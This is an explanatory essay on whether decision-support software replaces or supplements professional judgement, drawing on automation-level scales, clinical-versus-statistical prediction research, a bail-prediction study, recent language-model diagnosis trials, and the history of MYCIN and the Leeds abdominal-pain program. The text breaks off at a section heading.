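# Do Decision-Support Systems Replace or Supplement Professional Judgement?

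## What is a decision-support system, and what would it mean for one to replace judgement?

When a hospital doctor orders a drug, the ordering software commonly checks the dose before the order reaches the pharmacy. Suppose the doctor orders gentamicin, an antibiotic that leaves the body through the kidneys, for an eighty-year-old patient whose blood test suggests failing kidneys. The software displays a warning that the dose is high for the patient's kidney function. The doctor can lower the dose, pick another antibiotic, or close the warning and let the order stand.

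A decision-support system is software that gives a person case-specific information or advice for a decision that the person formally makes. A handbook page on gentamicin does not qualify, because it is the same for every patient. Such systems give judges risk scores for defendants, give lenders credit scores, and flag doubtful benefit claims for caseworkers. People have disagreed since the 1970s about whether the software replaces the professional's judgement or supplements it.

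Professional judgement here means a trained person's decision about a particular case where no fixed procedure settles the answer. A doctor does not need judgement in this sense to look up the gentamicin limit, but does need it to decide whether to keep to the limit when the patient also has a severe infection that a lower dose might fail to control. The doctor then has to weigh the risk of kidney damage against the danger of the infection for that patient.

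### How the software arrives at its advice

Four different kinds of program could produce advice for that doctor. The oldest kind follows hand-written rules, such as displaying a warning if the drug is gentamicin and kidney function is below a certain value. Expert systems, typical of the 1970s and 1980s, are more ambitious programs of this kind that reason from rules or other knowledge their builders took from human experts. The best-known medical example is MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised on antibiotics for serious infections.

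Researchers build a statistical formula from records of past cases. They choose a handful of variables, fit a weight to each, and add up the weighted values. A heart-risk calculator, for example, combines age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking into a percentage chance of a heart attack in the next ten years.

Machine-learned models differ from statistical formulas in degree. Both come from past cases, but machine-learned models may have millions of adjustable numbers and can take in raw data such as images or electrical traces. A model might flag a heart tracing that suggests a weak heart muscle, based on a pattern that no cardiologist wrote down as a rule.

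Language models are machine-learned too, but developers train them on very large bodies of text and their output is prose. A doctor might type in a patient's history and ask which diagnoses she has overlooked.

These differences affect what a professional can check. A doctor can read the gentamicin rule and notice that it leaves out the severity of the infection. She can recompute a short formula by hand. She can't check a large machine-learned model in either way, although designers often attach an explanation to its output. The reasons a language model gives for its answer may not match the process that produced it.

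Researchers' questions have changed along with the software. According to *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), early researchers, who often studied rule-based systems, asked how much of a task to automate. Machine learning led researchers to ask when people should rely on an output that is good but imperfect. Some recent prototypes use generative models to help people compare alternatives without recommending one.

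### Levels of automation

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, sets out the standard vocabulary for the older question of how much to automate. It divides a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. Designers can automate each function heavily or lightly, independently of the others. For choosing, the paper uses a ten-step scale of automation, adapted from one that Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 for remotely controlled undersea vehicles.

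| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out that option if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then carries it out |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
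| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program selects that step |
| 10 | Selects and acts with no regard to the person |

The software behind the gentamicin message highly automates two of the four functions. It fetches the blood result without anyone asking, then works out the kidney function and compares it with the dose. It contributes little to choosing what to do, since it suggests no alternative.

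Small changes to the design would move it up the scale. If the message proposes a specific lower dose and the doctor is free to ignore it, the system is at level 4. If the software writes the lower dose into the order and sends it to the pharmacy after ten minutes unless the doctor objects, it is at level 6. At level 7, the software lowers the dose immediately and notifies the doctor. The medical content is the same in all three versions, but if the doctor does nothing, the patient gets the doctor's original dose at level 4 and the software's dose at levels 6 and 7.

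American medicine has its own classification of software for billing. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains CPT, the set of codes that describes medical services, and its *CPT Appendix S* sorts software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. The panel that oversees the codes accepted a revised version in May 2026. Assistive software presents relevant data without deriving a score or drawing a conclusion. Augmentative software derives something new, such as a risk score, but does not interpret the data independently. The codes the AMA added for 2025 put AI analysis of electrocardiograms, echocardiograms and chest images in the augmentative class.

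Under the same appendix, autonomous software generates the interpretation itself and has three levels. Level I software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, which a doctor must accept or reject. Level II software must leave a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it happens. Level III software starts the action itself and continues unless a doctor intervenes. The three versions of the gentamicin system would fall roughly at Levels I, II and III.

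These labels can mislead. In the stricter sense, an autonomous system is one whose output takes effect without a professional approving that case first, and Level I does not meet that definition. The AMA uses "augmentative" for a type of output, so the label is not evidence of augmentation as a measured result, where professionals do better with the system than without it.

Critics of the ten-step scale object that it can represent only cases in which more automation means less human control. A doctor who sets her own thresholds for warnings arguably has more automation and more control. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. The scale is still useful for reminding people that software alone doesn't determine a system's role in a decision, since a hospital can move the same rule from level 4 to level 6 by changing a setting.

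### Four things that "replace" can mean

People who argue over whether software replaces doctors are often arguing about different events.

In the plainest sense of replacement, the software does a task that a person used to do. Doctors and pharmacists once looked up the dose of gentamicin in a handbook and worked out the adjustment for kidney function on paper. Where the software does this for every order, it has replaced them at that task, and few of them will want to go back to doing it themselves.

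A stronger claim is that the output settles the decision, whoever signs the order. If the doctors on a ward accept every proposed dose without looking, the software's dose is the dose. High agreement does not prove this, however. A doctor who accepts 98 proposals out of 100 may have considered each one and found 98 of them sensible. To tell her apart from a colleague who clicks through, one has to see what each of them does with a bad proposal. (Automation bias is the name for following a system's advice, or its silence, when other evidence shows it to be wrong.)

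Formal authority depends on the rules about whose approval the order needs before it takes effect. A hospital or a legislature can give that authority to a system, as in the level 6 and level 7 versions, or leave it with the doctor. One can usually find out which by reading the policy, without observing anyone at work.

Finally, a profession may shrink because employers need fewer of its members. This is a change in the labour market, and it does not follow from any of the other three. A hospital might automate every dose calculation and hire more doctors because each one can now treat more patients. Or it might cut posts while the remaining doctors keep the same authority as before.

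The level 4 gentamicin system replaces the doctor in calculating a dose but supplements her in authorising it, because nothing happens without her order. It can therefore be right to call the system either a replacement or an aid. The hard disagreement is usually over whether the output settles the decision. That depends on what doctors do when the message appears, and on how much time and information they have to do anything else, so a job description can't resolve it.

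### The original doctrine: support, not replacement

The idea that software should only support decision-makers is as old as the field. Keen and Scott Morton (1978), two management scholars, gave the classic definition in their book on the subject. They wrote that computers should assist managers with semi-structured tasks, "support, rather than replace, managerial judgement", and improve the effectiveness of decisions more than their efficiency. *Decision Support Systems*, a survey of the young field that Jarvis wrote for the US Army in 1978, quotes this wording alongside six other definitions from the same few years.

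Jarvis also explained that decision support caught on partly because efforts to replace human decision-making with computers had stalled. From the late 1950s, organisations had handed one kind of decision after another to computers. By the early 1970s, breakthroughs were coming less often, and managers were receiving boxes of printouts from which they read a few numbers at most. He judged that computers had nearly reached their limit as a replacement.

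The restriction to semi-structured problems goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who separated "programmed" decisions, for which a definite procedure exists, from "nonprogrammed" ones. In *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (Gorry and Morton, 1971), Scott Morton and his colleague Anthony Gorry renamed these "structured" and "unstructured" and combined the distinction with Simon's three phases of problem solving: intelligence (noticing that a decision is needed), design (working out the possible courses of action) and choice.

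A problem is fully structured if someone can write down rules for all three phases. Gorry and Morton's example was restocking a warehouse when the firm knows its costs and can predict demand and delivery times well. When stock falls to the reorder point, a formula gives the quantity, and the order goes out. If no phase has rules, the computer can only fetch data and display it usefully. In a semi-structured problem, only one or two of the phases have rules.

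Keen and Scott Morton confined the doctrine to semi-structured problems because these are too large or complex for unaided judgement and too ambiguous for a program to handle from end to end. Judgement adds nothing to a structured problem, so a firm may as well give the work to a clerk or a machine. On a wholly unstructured problem, a machine can offer little beyond data. The gentamicin order is semi-structured because rules cover detecting a high dose and calculating a lower one, but not weighing the risk to the kidneys against the need to treat the infection.

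The doctrine therefore always allowed computers to replace human judgement in some decisions. Scott Morton (1978), in *Some Perspectives on Computerized Management Decision Making Systems*, listed decisions that companies' computers were already making, including how to schedule refineries, how to assign staff and whether to extend credit to a customer. He accepted that computers could "replace or supplant the human decision maker" for structured problems in a predictable setting.

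Whether a system replaces or supports judgement then depends on where the line between structured and semi-structured problems falls, and that line can move a long way, as Scott Morton's own example of chess shows. He considered the middle game effectively unstructured, and no program of the time gave a good player serious opposition. He therefore proposed a support system for chess players. The computer would supply openings from a store of past games and play out the endgame by exhaustive search, but in the middle game it would only point out obvious moves and pitfalls and answer "what if" questions. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which played the middle game itself, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match.

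Keen and Scott Morton allowed for this, since their unstructured decisions, as Jarvis quotes the definition, include those that "have not yet been examined in depth". Anyone who relies on the doctrine today has to argue that a given decision is unstructured by nature, and not just for lack of better data or a better model. That argument is easier to make about medicine than about chess. The rules of chess define winning, and the board shows everything that matters, whereas the right dose for a very sick patient may depend on what the patient wants and on facts missing from the record.

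Another question is which phase of a decision the software should support. In what Sivaraman and colleagues call the conventional arrangement, the program makes a recommendation and the user accepts or ignores it, so the help comes at the point of choice. They studied the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive care. Guidelines exist, but it is often unclear whether to give a particular patient more fluid or start drugs that raise blood pressure. Researchers have built models that recommend a plan, but according to Sivaraman and colleagues, none has entered practice because of worries about bias and because the advice fits poorly with how experts decide.

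They instead built displays from eight kinds of cue, including a recommended plan, unusual features of the case and what colleagues had done. When 25 physicians worked through complex cases while thinking aloud, some cues helped them resolve contradictions and others prompted them to consider an alternative. The method can show what influences reasoning but not whether patients would fare better. The findings suggest that software can support judgement without offering a verdict to accept or reject.

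The doctrine also rested on a factual claim. Scott Morton wrote of situations in which a human and a machine together do better than either alone, and Jarvis described the whole field in much the same terms. This is now called complementarity. It is a stronger claim than augmentation, which requires only that professionals do better with the system than without it. Scott Morton pointed to the rapid spread of applications and to firms such as Westinghouse that said they found them invaluable. This is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't measure the quality of decisions. Testing the claim requires comparing the person alone, the software alone, and the two together on the same cases. If the software alone did best, the 1978 argument for keeping a person in the decision would fail, and the case would have to rest on other grounds, such as the need for someone to answer for the result.

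## How good is professional judgement without a system?

Psychologists were comparing professionals with formulas long before anyone spoke of decision support. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a University of Minnesota psychologist who also treated patients, published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The book compares how well professionals and formulas predict an outcome, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole, when both have the same facts about the person. Meehl called a prediction clinical if someone thought the facts over and reached a conclusion, and statistical if a formula or table combined them. The facts can include an interviewer's impressions, if someone records them as ratings. Meehl was therefore testing how well people combine information, not how well they collect it.

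He found about 20 studies that made the comparison. In all but one, the formula did as well as the professionals or better.

### What later studies found

By the 1990s, 136 studies had compared professionals' predictions with those of formulas. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled them and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and professionals were substantially better in 6% to 16%. An earlier review of the same literature, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996), counted 64 studies that favoured the formula, 64 that were roughly even and 8 that favoured the professional.

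Formulas and professionals tied in nearly half of the studies, so formulas are not usually much more accurate, but they are seldom less accurate. Even when the two tie, a formula costs far less than a psychologist. The professionals' experience made no consistent difference to the result, and they did relatively worse when they had interview material. A second meta-analysis, by Aegisdottir and her colleagues (2006), found a similar gain of about 13% for statistical methods in its most strictly chosen sample. The two reviews draw on overlapping studies, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

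Professionals and formulas can both predict poorly. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes parole in Pennsylvania, where interviewers rated each prisoner's prospects and the board almost always followed their recommendation. None of the ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with what released prisoners went on to do (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Three facts from the file (the type of offence, the number of past convictions and the number of broken prison rules) together had a correlation of 0.22. The comparison is a little unfair to the interviewers, because the board had not released the prisoners the interviewers thought most dangerous, so nobody could check those judgements.

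### Why simple formulas win

Suppose a parole office scores each of those three facts from 0 to 2, adds the scores, and predicts reoffending when the total is 4 or more. An expert weights the same three facts in the same way, but her rating, also out of 6, varies by a point or two depending on how the interview went, which case came before, and how tired she is. The figures below are invented.

| Prisoner | Convictions | Broken rules | Offence type | Rule's total | Expert's rating | Reoffended? |
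|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | No |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| D | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | No |
| F | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | No |
| G | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| H | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The rule is right about seven of the eight prisoners and the expert about four. Both miss H. The expert gets B, C and F wrong only because her ratings are inconsistent. E and F have identical files, yet she predicts that one will reoffend and the other won't. She understands what matters, and she is no harsher than the rule overall, since both columns add up to 25. The gap is much smaller in the published studies than in these eight made-up cases.

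Her rating can be written as a sum:

rating = convictions + broken rules + offence type + drift

If the drift in the expert's ratings has nothing to do with who reoffends, removing it can only help on average. A researcher could test this by collecting a few hundred of her ratings, fitting a formula that predicts them from the three facts, and using the formula in her place. The drift would mostly cancel out in the fitting, so this model of the expert should predict reoffending better than she does, even though it was built without any information about who reoffended.

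Lewis Goldberg's *Man versus Model of Man* (1970) compared 29 clinical psychologists with formulas, each fitted to one psychologist's judgements. The psychologists had read the personality-test scores of 861 psychiatric patients and judged whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. On average, their judgements had a correlation of 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the formulas. The gain was small, but it came from consistency alone, because the formulas used only the test scores that the psychologists had seen.

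Robyn Dawes went further in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He put the test scores on a common scale and weighted them equally, which requires knowing only whether a high score points towards psychosis or away from it. For Goldberg's patients, the result had a correlation of 0.34 with the true diagnoses, higher than that of the psychologists or the models of them. Random weights in the right direction reached 0.30, and weights fitted to the true diagnoses reached 0.46.

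Equal weights work because the factors in such problems tend to overlap. A prisoner with many convictions has often broken many prison rules too, so counting one of these factors double hardly changes how prisoners rank. Fitted weights are better when there are plenty of past cases, but with only a few dozen they reflect chance patterns in the sample. Dawes took his results as evidence that experts are good at choosing which factors to look at and judging whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, but bad at combining them. On that view, the formula still relies on the expert's knowledge of the factors and replaces her only in combining them.

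An expert can also give weight to something irrelevant. A prisoner who is charming in an interview may be no safer than one who is sullen, but the interviewer can't easily set the impression aside. This would explain why professionals in Grove's review did relatively worse when they had interview material. The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude from this literature that experts making high-stakes judgements would often do better to ignore most of the evidence, and sometimes to hand the caseload over to a formula simple enough for a bright child to work out.

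### When the expert may know better

Meehl himself gave the best-known reply. In his example, a formula uses a professor's age, subject and personality to predict whether he will go to the cinema tonight, and gives a probability of 90%. Then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick with the formula. It leaves out broken legs because they are too rare among cinema-going professors, but this one is enough to predict that he will stay at home.

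Professionals sometimes learn a fact that justifies overruling a formula. A parole interviewer, for example, may learn that a prisoner with a long record is now paralysed. But many ordinary facts also seem to justify it when one is looking at a particular person. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions and is right 80 times in 100, and an expert reverses it in ten cases. If the formula was wrong in six of those ten, accuracy rises to 82%. If she picked the ten no better than chance, the formula was wrong in only two of them, and accuracy falls to 74%. Her reversals improve accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases she picks, although it is wrong in just a fifth of cases overall. Whether professionals manage this when they overrule real systems is a separate empirical question.

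Another reply is that some experts' intuition is very good. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who sensed that a building was about to collapse, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust when the setting contains cues that reliably predict outcomes and the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care, whose work meets both conditions, can tell that a premature baby has an infection before the blood test shows it. Picking individual shares does not meet the first condition. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

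This helps to explain why formulas did so well in Meehl's literature. Much of it concerns what people will do months or years later, where the patterns are weak and the professional seldom hears how things turned out. A formula can use a weak pattern because it applies the pattern every time. It would be a mistake to extend the result to everything a professional does, because the same person may have good intuition for one task and poor intuition for another. A doctor who orders gentamicin sees the patient's next kidney test within days, but she may never find out if the drug damages the patient's hearing after discharge.

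The comparisons also assume a single outcome to score. A parole board may release an old man despite a fair chance that he will reoffend, because he is dying or because it thinks he has served enough. A study that scores only reoffending counts this as a prediction error, even though the board was considering more than the risk of reoffending. More accurate formulas don't remove this objection, because it concerns the purpose of the decision.

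### Predicting who will miss court

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues addressed several of these objections in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail decisions in New York City. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court so, unusually, it specified what they should predict. The data covered about 758,000 such decisions from 2008 to 2013. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on defendants' ages, current charges and past records to predict who would fail to appear.

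Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56% of those released failed to appear in court. In a simulation where the model chose whom to jail, missed court dates could be cut by up to 24.7% with the same number jailed, or the number jailed could be cut by up to 41.9% with no change in missed court dates.

Those figures depend on outcomes that nobody observed. If the model would release a defendant whom the judge jailed, nobody knows whether he would have come back to court. He might also have been riskier than he looked on paper, because the judge saw something in the courtroom that the data leave out. Scoring the model only on defendants whom judges released would leave out these disagreements.

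The researchers solved part of the problem by comparing lenient and strict judges, who receive cases more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. If the model jails the 10 with the highest predicted risk from the lenient judge's 90, 80 remain free, as many as the strict judge released. The lenient judge did release all 80, so court records show who came back, and the researchers can compare their record with that of the strict judge's 80. The defendants left free by the model had a much better record. The extra defendants jailed by the strict judges came from across the range of risk, rather than being the next-riskiest.

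This method tests only whether the model is better at choosing extra people to jail. To estimate what would happen if it decided every case, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records. When they assumed instead that jailed defendants were riskier, the gains shrank but did not disappear. The headline percentages therefore depend more on assumptions than the comparison between lenient and strict judges does.

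They also repeated Goldberg's experiment on a much larger scale. A model trained to imitate the judges' release decisions, with no information about who returned to court, did better than the judges. If judges had departed from their usual pattern because they had noticed something important in the courtroom, the model should have done worse than they did, so on average their departures were noise.

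Judges may also care about things the law doesn't ask them to predict. The researchers checked some of these and found that a release rule could reduce both rearrests, including for violent crime, and racial disparities in jailing. They could not check whether a judge had released someone out of mercy, or so that a child would have a parent at home. The study also simulates a court in which the model's choice always takes effect, but judges who receive risk scores in practice can ignore them.

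### Language models against doctors

Before the formulas in Meehl's studies could be used, someone had to turn each case into numbers. Language models can read the notes as doctors and nurses wrote them, so diagnosis can be compared in the same way. The results have changed quickly. In *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations*, Williams, Miao and colleagues (2024) gave notes from emergency departments to OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and asked it whether each patient needed admission, a scan or antibiotics. Its accuracy was 8% lower than that of a resident, a doctor still in specialist training.

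*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) reported the opposite for diagnosis, using OpenAI's o1-preview and o1 models. *Science* published the final version in April 2026 without "superhuman" in the title. Five of the Harvard-led team's six experiments used written cases. On 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o1-preview's list of possible diagnoses included the right one 78.3% of the time. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, its median score was 86%, against 34% for physicians using conventional resources, though the physicians' scores came from an earlier study.

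The preprint's abstract describes superhuman ability in all the experiments, but the results are more mixed. On six diagnostic cases that had never been made public, the model's median score was 97% and the physicians' was 74%, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The model was not significantly better than physicians at listing the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

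The sixth experiment is the most relevant to practice. It used the records of real patients at a Boston emergency department at three points: arrival, the first examination by a doctor, and admission to a ward or intensive care. The o1 model and two experienced physicians each listed possible diagnoses from the same text. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them, and mostly said they couldn't tell when asked to guess. According to Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the published version found that the model identified the diagnosis at arrival for 67% of 76 patients, against 55% and 50% for the two physicians. The gap was narrower later on. In the preprint, which had 79 cases, the model reached 79.7% at admission and the physicians 75.9% and 68.4%.

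Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, told Michigan Public in *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) that the model works with the messy data of a real emergency department. That is fair as a description of the text, but nurses and doctors had already decided what to ask the patient, what to examine and what to write down. The model replaced a physician reading a chart, but still depended on the clinicians who wrote it. A doctor at the bedside can also see that a patient is grey and sweating, even if nobody has recorded it. Brodeur and colleagues themselves point out that emergency decisions are often less about naming the disease than about who needs treatment first, what to do immediately and where the patient should go next.

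MIRA, an agent that a team from Dresden and Heidelberg built on OpenAI models, questions the patient, orders tests, reads the results and writes a treatment plan. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) describes the team's study, published in *Nature* in June 2026, in which MIRA did this work in a simulated hospital. The researchers rebuilt more than 500 real emergency cases from old records, and a second program played each patient, answering from the documented history. MIRA and the physicians in the study had the same tools and could choose from the same set of more than 85,000 actions.

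Four board-certified physicians matched the recorded diagnosis in 78.1% of 311 cases, while MIRA matched it in 87.8% of the same cases. A mixed group of specialists and residents reached 71.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. The physicians chose the correct procedure in 38.3% of cases and MIRA in 53.5%, as Topol reports in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*. MIRA ordered more blood tests than the physicians but far fewer scans.

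Several features of the test may have favoured the machine. The cases covered only eight conditions, but someone who walks into an emergency department may have any of hundreds, or nothing serious at all. The simulated patients probably gave more orderly answers than frightened people do. The physicians worked in German emergency care, but the records were American. Those records are available to researchers everywhere, and according to The Decoder, the MIRA team could not rule out that the underlying models had seen them in training.

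An average over such cases also depends heavily on which diseases the patients have. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a successor to MIRA on 546 admissions from the same Boston hospital's records. Its average accuracy with three newer language models was between 86.1% and 91.7%, while four physicians had correctly diagnosed 77.6% of a sample of 290 cases from an overlapping set. Appendicitis and gallbladder inflammation made up half of the 546 admissions, and the models were right about appendicitis almost every time. They scored between 37% and 53% on pneumonia, and between 23% and 40% on bleeding around the brain, which can kill within hours, although there were only seven such patients. An emergency department with a smaller share of appendicitis cases would see a lower average from the same software.

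All these simulations score answers against the diagnosis that the hospital recorded, so if the hospital was wrong, a physician or program that gave the correct diagnosis loses the point. No patient received treatment based on these answers, so the studies can't show whether fewer people would have died or suffered a complication. Topol thinks finding out would take a randomised trial with three groups of patients, treated by the software alone, by clinicians alone, or by both together. He doesn't expect one soon, because it would be hard to fund and the models keep changing.

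## Why did the first medical expert systems not take over?

By the late 1970s, computer programs were matching specialists on written cases, more than forty years before language models did, but hospitals hardly used these programs. Their developers wrote frankly about what went wrong, so the usual explanations can be checked against particular systems.

### How MYCIN worked

The Stanford team that built MYCIN, a program for serious infections, first wanted software that would check doctors' antibiotic prescriptions and warn of unsuitable ones, according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the team's history of the project. It would have worked much like the gentamicin warning in today's ordering software, but it needed data from three Stanford computers, in the pharmacy, the clinical laboratory and the bacteriology laboratory. Linking them was difficult, so the team instead built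 a program that doctors would consult by typing the facts into a terminal.

The program's medical knowledge eventually grew to about 500 if-then rules, which infection specialists helped to write. Van Melle gives an example in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. If an organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and able to live without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence (strength 0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

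MYCIN worked backwards from what it had to find out. To identify an organism, it fetched every rule with a conclusion about identity and checked each rule's conditions. The *Bacteroides* rule required the organism's shape, so MYCIN looked for other rules that could establish the shape and prompted the doctor for it if they failed. If she didn't know, MYCIN ignored the *Bacteroides* rule. She could type WHY to see which rule had led to a question, but she could not enter a fact she thought crucial until MYCIN prompted her for it.

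The 0.6 in the rule is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors X and Y, the combined factor is X + Y(1 − X). Suppose one rule supports *Bacteroides* at 0.6 and another at 0.5. The first leaves a gap of 0.4 to full certainty, and the second closes half of that gap:

0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8

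Doubt about a condition weakens the rule. If the doctor is sure of the stain and the shape but only 0.5 certain that the organism lives without oxygen, the rule contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

Certainty factors are not probabilities, and *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another of the team's accounts, describes several faults in them. The combined factor rises quickly towards 1 when many weak rules agree. Five rules at 0.3 each give 0.83, even if all five rest on much the same evidence. The factors also mix how likely an infection is with how dangerous it would be to miss. The rule about *Pseudomonas* in burned patients has extra weight because that infection is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics.

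These faults did little harm in practice because MYCIN chose drugs to cover all the likely bacteria and did not have to identify the one responsible. In van Melle's sample consultation, the doctor answers some 50 questions about a 55-year-old man with a blood infection. MYCIN lists four possible bacteria and recommends gentamicin for all of them, with a note to modify the dose if the kidneys are failing.

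### The blinded test

An early evaluation of MYCIN's advice on blood infections was hard to interpret, because the judges were not blinded and disagreed about the best treatment. The team therefore hid the prescribers' identities in its next study, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979). A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment that the hospital had actually given. Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions, without knowing that one prescriber was a computer.

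| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases (of 10) in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 62.5% | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 60% | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 57.5% | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 4 | 55% | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 42.5% | 0 |
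| Medical student | 30% | 3 |

Each prescriber received 80 ratings, and MYCIN beat the best faculty member by only two, so it is safer to conclude that it matched the specialists than that it was better. MYCIN was more selective than the county hospital's doctors, who also covered every organism but did so by prescribing two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases. In six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

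Nobody scored very high because the judges disagreed with one another. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, as four of the judges had done. The other four had added a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases is a small number. The study compared the program alone with people alone, so it could not show whether a doctor would prescribe better after consulting MYCIN.

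No hospital ever used MYCIN routinely. Its builders explain why in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer its questions, often by retyping laboratory results that were already on another Stanford computer. When the shared research machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour. The team expected doctors to reject the program for these reasons, however good its advice, and stopped active work on it in late 1978.

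### The Leeds program

In Leeds, the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues took a different approach, drawing medical knowledge from counts of past patients. They built a program to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. It chose among seven possibilities, including appendicitis and "non-specific" pain, for which doctors find no particular cause.

The program used Bayes' rule, which combines how common a disease is with how often patients with that disease have a given finding. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 of every 100 patients have appendicitis and the other 70 have non-specific pain. In past cases, the pain moved to the lower right of the abdomen in 60% of the appendicitis patients and 10% of the others. Of the next 100 patients, we would expect 18 with appendicitis and 7 without it to report this, so a patient who reports it has an 18 in 25 (72%) chance of having appendicitis. The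 real program repeated the calculation for many findings and all seven conditions.

In 1972 de Dombal and his colleagues published a trial of a diagnostic program on 304 patients at the General Infirmary in Leeds. The program's diagnosis was correct for 91.8% of them, against 79.6% for the senior clinician. Hasman recounts in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* that the team prepared by checking whether different doctors recorded the same findings for the same patient. They then dropped the items that doctors interpreted too differently and wrote exact definitions for the rest.

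To find out whether the counting was necessary, the researchers ran a companion test on 472 patients, replacing the frequencies from past cases with doctors' own estimates of how often each finding occurs in each disease. The program's accuracy dropped significantly. Experts may know which factors matter, as Dawes argued, but this result suggests that they are much less reliable at estimating how often things happen. MYCIN also used experts' estimates, but they caused less trouble there, probably because covering several likely organisms does not require ranking them exactly.

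The largest trial, reported in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986), covered 16,737 patients at eight British centres. It mostly compared a period before the program arrived with a period afterwards. The first doctor to see the patient, usually a junior one, made the correct diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before and 65.3% after. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgeons removed it fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, but the drop could have been due to chance.

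Some of this improvement came from a structured form that doctors used to record the patient's history and examination. At some hospitals, one group had the form without the computer, and their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7%. With both the form and the computer, accuracy reached 64.8%. The form, which reminded doctors what to ask, therefore accounted for about half of the gain. A before-and-after comparison also can't rule out the effect of other changes at the hospitals over the same years.

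The program itself was correct in 68.2% of the cases that staff ran through it, compared with 91.8% in the first Leeds trial. These cases did not include patients whose diagnosis the doctor thought obvious, but adding them raised the figure only to a little over 70%. More junior doctors were now examining the patients, and the program depended on what they found and wrote down.

A later study from Scotland, Sutton's *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989), was less favourable. It tested the program on 6,962 cases at three hospitals. The program's accuracy was between 48% and 59%, and an amended version reached 56% to 62%, but the clinicians were right 65% of the time. Sutton concluded that programs based on Bayes' rule had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

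Sutton's figures are a good reason not to let the program decide alone, but they don't show whether it could help doctors, because he compared the program with the doctors. Adams and colleagues had compared doctors before and after they received the system. A program that is less accurate than a doctor can still help her if it is right about some of the patients she gets wrong and she can tell when to follow its advice.

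### The "Greek Oracle"

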